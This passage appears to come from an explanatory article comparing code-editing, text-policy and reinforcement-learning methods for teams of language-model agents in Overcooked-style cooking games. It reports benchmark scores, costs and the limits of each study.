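One rule originally counted bread as available if there was at least one piece, so both agents could plan to use the same piece. The language model raised the minimum to two, and the score rose from 160 to 180. An earlier edit removed a reference to plates, which the game doesn't treat as an ingredient, and the score rose from −40 to 100.

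CoWork-X still learns centrally, since one language model edits one file for both agents using a record of the whole team's play. This helps in situations like the climbing game, where one edit could move both agents to the faster way of passing pots at the same time. However, CoWork-X also needs much of what a MAPPO update needs after deployment, including a team score, a joint record and a way to send every agent the new version.

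### The burger experiment

Lin and colleagues tested CoWork-X in a game based on Overcooked, with three kinds of burger and up to four open orders. A delivered order earned 20 points, an intermediate step such as chopping lettuce earned 5, and a failed order lost 10. CoWork-X started with a deliberately broken library that scored −60.

In the three comparison methods, a language model chose tasks every 25 steps during the game. ReAct reasoned in writing before each choice. The Reflexion version also wrote reflections every 75 steps. DPT-WToM combined quick choices with slower reflection and reasoning about the partner's intentions. Every method used the same language model, Gemini 3 Pro.

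The table gives average scores, then the time and tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) each game took.

| Method | Games 1–10 | Games 11–20 | Games 21–30 | Seconds per game | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.5 | −16.5 | 13.5 | 182.3 | 79,126 |
| Reflexion | −58.0 | −50.0 | −45.0 | 67.7 | 35,635 |
| DPT-WToM | 3.5 | −10.5 | 25.5 | 71.0 | 30,090 |
| CoWork-X | 52.0 | 109.0 | 128.0 | 2.6 | 0 |

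Lin and colleagues report that the team's average improved from 52.0 over the first 10 games to 96.3 over the first 30. Both averages include the earlier games, so they understate how well the team was playing by the end.

CoWork-X uses its tokens between games, an average of 22,117 per game, which is fewer than any of the other methods. With editing included, a game took 160.3 seconds, more than twice as long as with Reflexion or DPT-WToM. The delay does less harm between games than during them, when an agent waiting for a language model can miss a handover. A MAPPO actor doesn't call a language model during games either, so the 2.6 seconds are not an advantage over MAPPO.

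The scores come from a single run of 30 games per method. CoWork-X scored between −40 and −60 in its first four games and then 160 in the fifth. In the 25 games after that, it fell back to −40 or −50 five times, twice in the last ten. Lin and colleagues attribute such collapses mostly to experimental edits. The team first reached 180, its highest score, in game 16, but averaged only 128 over the last ten games. If the developers had frozen the library after game 16, the team might have kept scoring 180, though random orders could have lowered that figure. Even so, there is a good case for freezing an edited library too when the kitchen doesn't change.

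The result also depends on the language model. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, in five runs of ten edits each. Scores settled above 120 in four of five runs with the Gemini models and GLM-4.7, but in only two of five with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2. Qwen-3-235B stayed near −60 because it kept using variables that don't exist in the game.

### Baselines that started afresh

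CoWork-X carried its library from game to game, but the other methods began every game without lessons from the last. Reflexion was designed to carry such lessons forward, so the version tested lacked its main feature. The three baselines' flat scores are expected from this set-up, so they don't show that code is a better store of experience than written notes.

*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) tests Reflexion more fairly, giving each self-improving method five rounds of updates. In the original Overcooked, Reflexion beat a fixed prompt in four of five layouts, scoring 138.5 against 73.3 in Forced Coordination. The two studies' numbers aren't comparable because their tasks and scoring differ, but Reflexion evidently can improve a team when it keeps its notes.

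The experiment included no MAPPO team for comparison, so it also doesn't show whether MAPPO would have scored above or below 180, or how much play it would have needed.

Lin and colleagues fault MAPPO for not adapting to changing partners, but they didn't vary the partners when they tested CoWork-X. Both agents ran the same file, saw the whole kitchen and played in one fixed set-up in which only the orders varied. Lin and colleagues list changing partners and new layouts among the conditions that could expose hidden faults in the edited code. The bread rule may have such a fault. It suits a partner who competes for bread, but if the partner never touched the bread, the robot would still fetch a second piece it doesn't need.

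CoWork-X's rules stay fixed during a game, as a MAPPO team's weights do. Its planner receives mainly ingredient counts, and the library that scored 180 contains no rule for tracking a partner's habits. If a cook changed habits halfway through a game, the rules could respond only to the effect on those counts until the next edit.

### Separate skills and shared lessons

Agents with different jobs need different instructions. LangMARL gives each agent its own policy, written in plain language. After a set of games, a central language model reads the complete record and writes separate feedback for each agent. Further language model calls use this feedback to rewrite the policies. This is CTDE, except that training changes text instead of weights. During execution, each agent acts on its own policy and observations, without the central model.

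In Forced Coordination, LangMARL scored 148.9, about ten points more than Reflexion. Its scores fell when every agent learned from the same team-level feedback, so it helped to identify which agent had caused a result, as COMA's individual advantages were meant to do. The published scores are from after five rounds of updates. The method allows more rounds, but someone has to collect the record and run the critic again for each one.

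*MASkills* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the instructions further, giving each agent a library of skills. The agent sees a short description of each skill and loads the full text only when it needs it. A central critic evaluates every skill an agent used by estimating how the team would have done without it. A language model then revises skills, adds new ones, merges those that overlap and removes those that don't help.

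Before an edit takes effect, MASkills tests it on tasks it hasn't used for learning. It accepts agent $i$'s new library $K'_i$ only if

$$\hat{J}(K'_i, K_{-i}) \ge \hat{J}(K_i, K_{-i}) - \delta$$

where $\hat{J}$ is the team's measured score, $K_i$ is the agent's old library, $K_{-i}$ stands for its partners' libraries and $\delta$ allows for noise. CoWork-X has no such test, so a bad edit costs it a whole game.

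On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, the full system succeeded 23.3% of the time with this check and 13.5% without it. A plain ReAct agent succeeded 18.4% of the time, so unchecked editing left the team worse off than having no skill library. On questions about long conversations, removing the check lowered the score from 17.2 to 6.6.

The check holds the partners' libraries constant, so it has the same weakness as agents that learn one at a time. It would reject an edit that moves only one agent to the faster way of passing pots, even if a matching edit for its partner would make the team better off. Two edits that pass separately can also clash when combined, as with the robots and the tray. MASkills didn't test these cases separately, and its teams had fairly fixed roles and mostly answered questions or used software tools.

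Agents can also write the lessons themselves. In *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team* (2025), they comment on the messages they receive and maintain a shared list of lessons about cooperation, which they keep updating during use. This is less centralised than CoWork-X's single editor, but the agents still need a channel for sharing the list.

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time* (2026) gave teams of language models a memory that lasted across a series of tasks. Overall scores rose in all but one combination of model and task, but the quality of collaboration sometimes did not. Other memory designs were more likely to lose their gains as the series went on, so a team can lose earlier improvements even as its memory grows.

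### Training the language models instead

Researchers who train language-model teams with reinforcement learning make the opposite complaint to Lin and colleagues. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, write that a frozen model can only be steered by prompts, "so its coordination failures are permanent". CoWork-X and MASkills are counterexamples, at least for failures that a written rule can fix.

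Much of this training doesn't use a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) runs several games with the same policies and compares each game's return with the group's average. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a team version, MAGRPO, and reports that GRPO is unstable when developers apply it to teams unchanged. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to critics in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*. Central and local critics did about equally well on short tasks with frequent rewards, but central critics did better when tasks were longer or rewards were rare.

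*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) gives each agent a recurrent memory that summarises the task and the partner's likely next action. During training, the simulator supplies facts that the agents can't observe, and the memory learns from them. After training, the agents no longer need the critic or those facts. Their weights stay fixed, but each agent's memory keeps changing with what the agent observes and the messages it receives.

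The trained pairs succeeded in 92.8% of attempts to gather resources in Minecraft and 94.4% of attempts to build a bridge. Pairs that relied on prompts alone never succeeded at either task. The tests used only a few maps, and the prompted pairs didn't revise their prompts between games, so the results don't show how a system like CoWork-X would have done.

Mao and Perrault's experiments come closest to separating the value of code from the value of training. They used small language models in three games. Before training, a larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each game's source code and drafted a set of options such as "pick up an onion". At each decision, the agent chose from a menu of the options then available, and ordinary code carried out its choice. Each agent then trained its own adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a shared frozen model.

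The table shows average results over 20 test episodes. Results are the number of apples that seven agents eat in Cleanup and Harvest, and the number of soups that two agents deliver in Overcooked.

| Set-up | Cleanup | Overcooked | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No menu, no training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu only | 0 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
| Training only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu and training | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

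Without the menu, the agents almost never earned a reward, so training had nothing to reinforce. With the menu but no training, they did well in Harvest and failed in the other two games. Code and weight updates therefore complemented each other here. However, these figures come from one training run, and nobody revised the menu after seeing how the agents played, so repeated editing might achieve more than the second row shows.

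The Overcooked score also doesn't show whether the agents learned to work together. Each agent's half of that kitchen contained everything needed for a soup, so a team could score well without cooperating. Mao and Perrault found that one agent had learned to do all the work while its partner stood idle. After training, Mao and Perrault tested the saved version with the highest training score. The agents no longer consult the larger model at that stage, and their options and weights stay fixed.

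### Edits and weight updates compared

CoWork-X needed little data. It reached 160 points after four games, or 2,000 steps, and its whole run of 30 games took 15,000 steps, compared with ten million for MAPPO on StarCraft. At one step a second, the run would take just over four hours, plus about 80 minutes of editing. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and CoWork-X had a large head start because its language model could already write code and roughly describe how to make a burger, and the developers had supplied the code for movement and the correct names for the game's variables.

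Editing also needs less equipment than training a team of language models. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each model its own group of graphics processors, with one process to generate play and another to update the weights, and keeps each model's data on-policy. An editor can work from old logs and needs only access to a language model. MAPPO's small networks need much less computing to train, so editing saves less equipment there.

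A person can read an edited rule and see which line changed, which is rarely possible with weights. But reading a rule doesn't show how well it works. In one CoWork-X run, the language model added rules about which agent owned a burger. The code was valid, but it prevented efficient handovers and lowered the score. Lin and colleagues also warn that generated code may contain security flaws.

Developers can undo a change to text, code or network weights by restoring an earlier version. With text or code, they can also remove one bad rule and keep the rest, which is harder with a network because a single update may change every weight.

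Rules work well when someone can describe the steps and see from the log which one failed, as in a kitchen that runs out of bread. They are less suited to skills that are difficult to put into words, such as how tightly to grip a wet bowl. Even in Hanabi, where every move is discrete, the coding agents in Chirra and colleagues' study scored below trained networks. For the two kitchen robots, it would be sensible to train networks to grip and carry, and to keep the choice of counter in a rule that the owner can edit when a new cook arrives.
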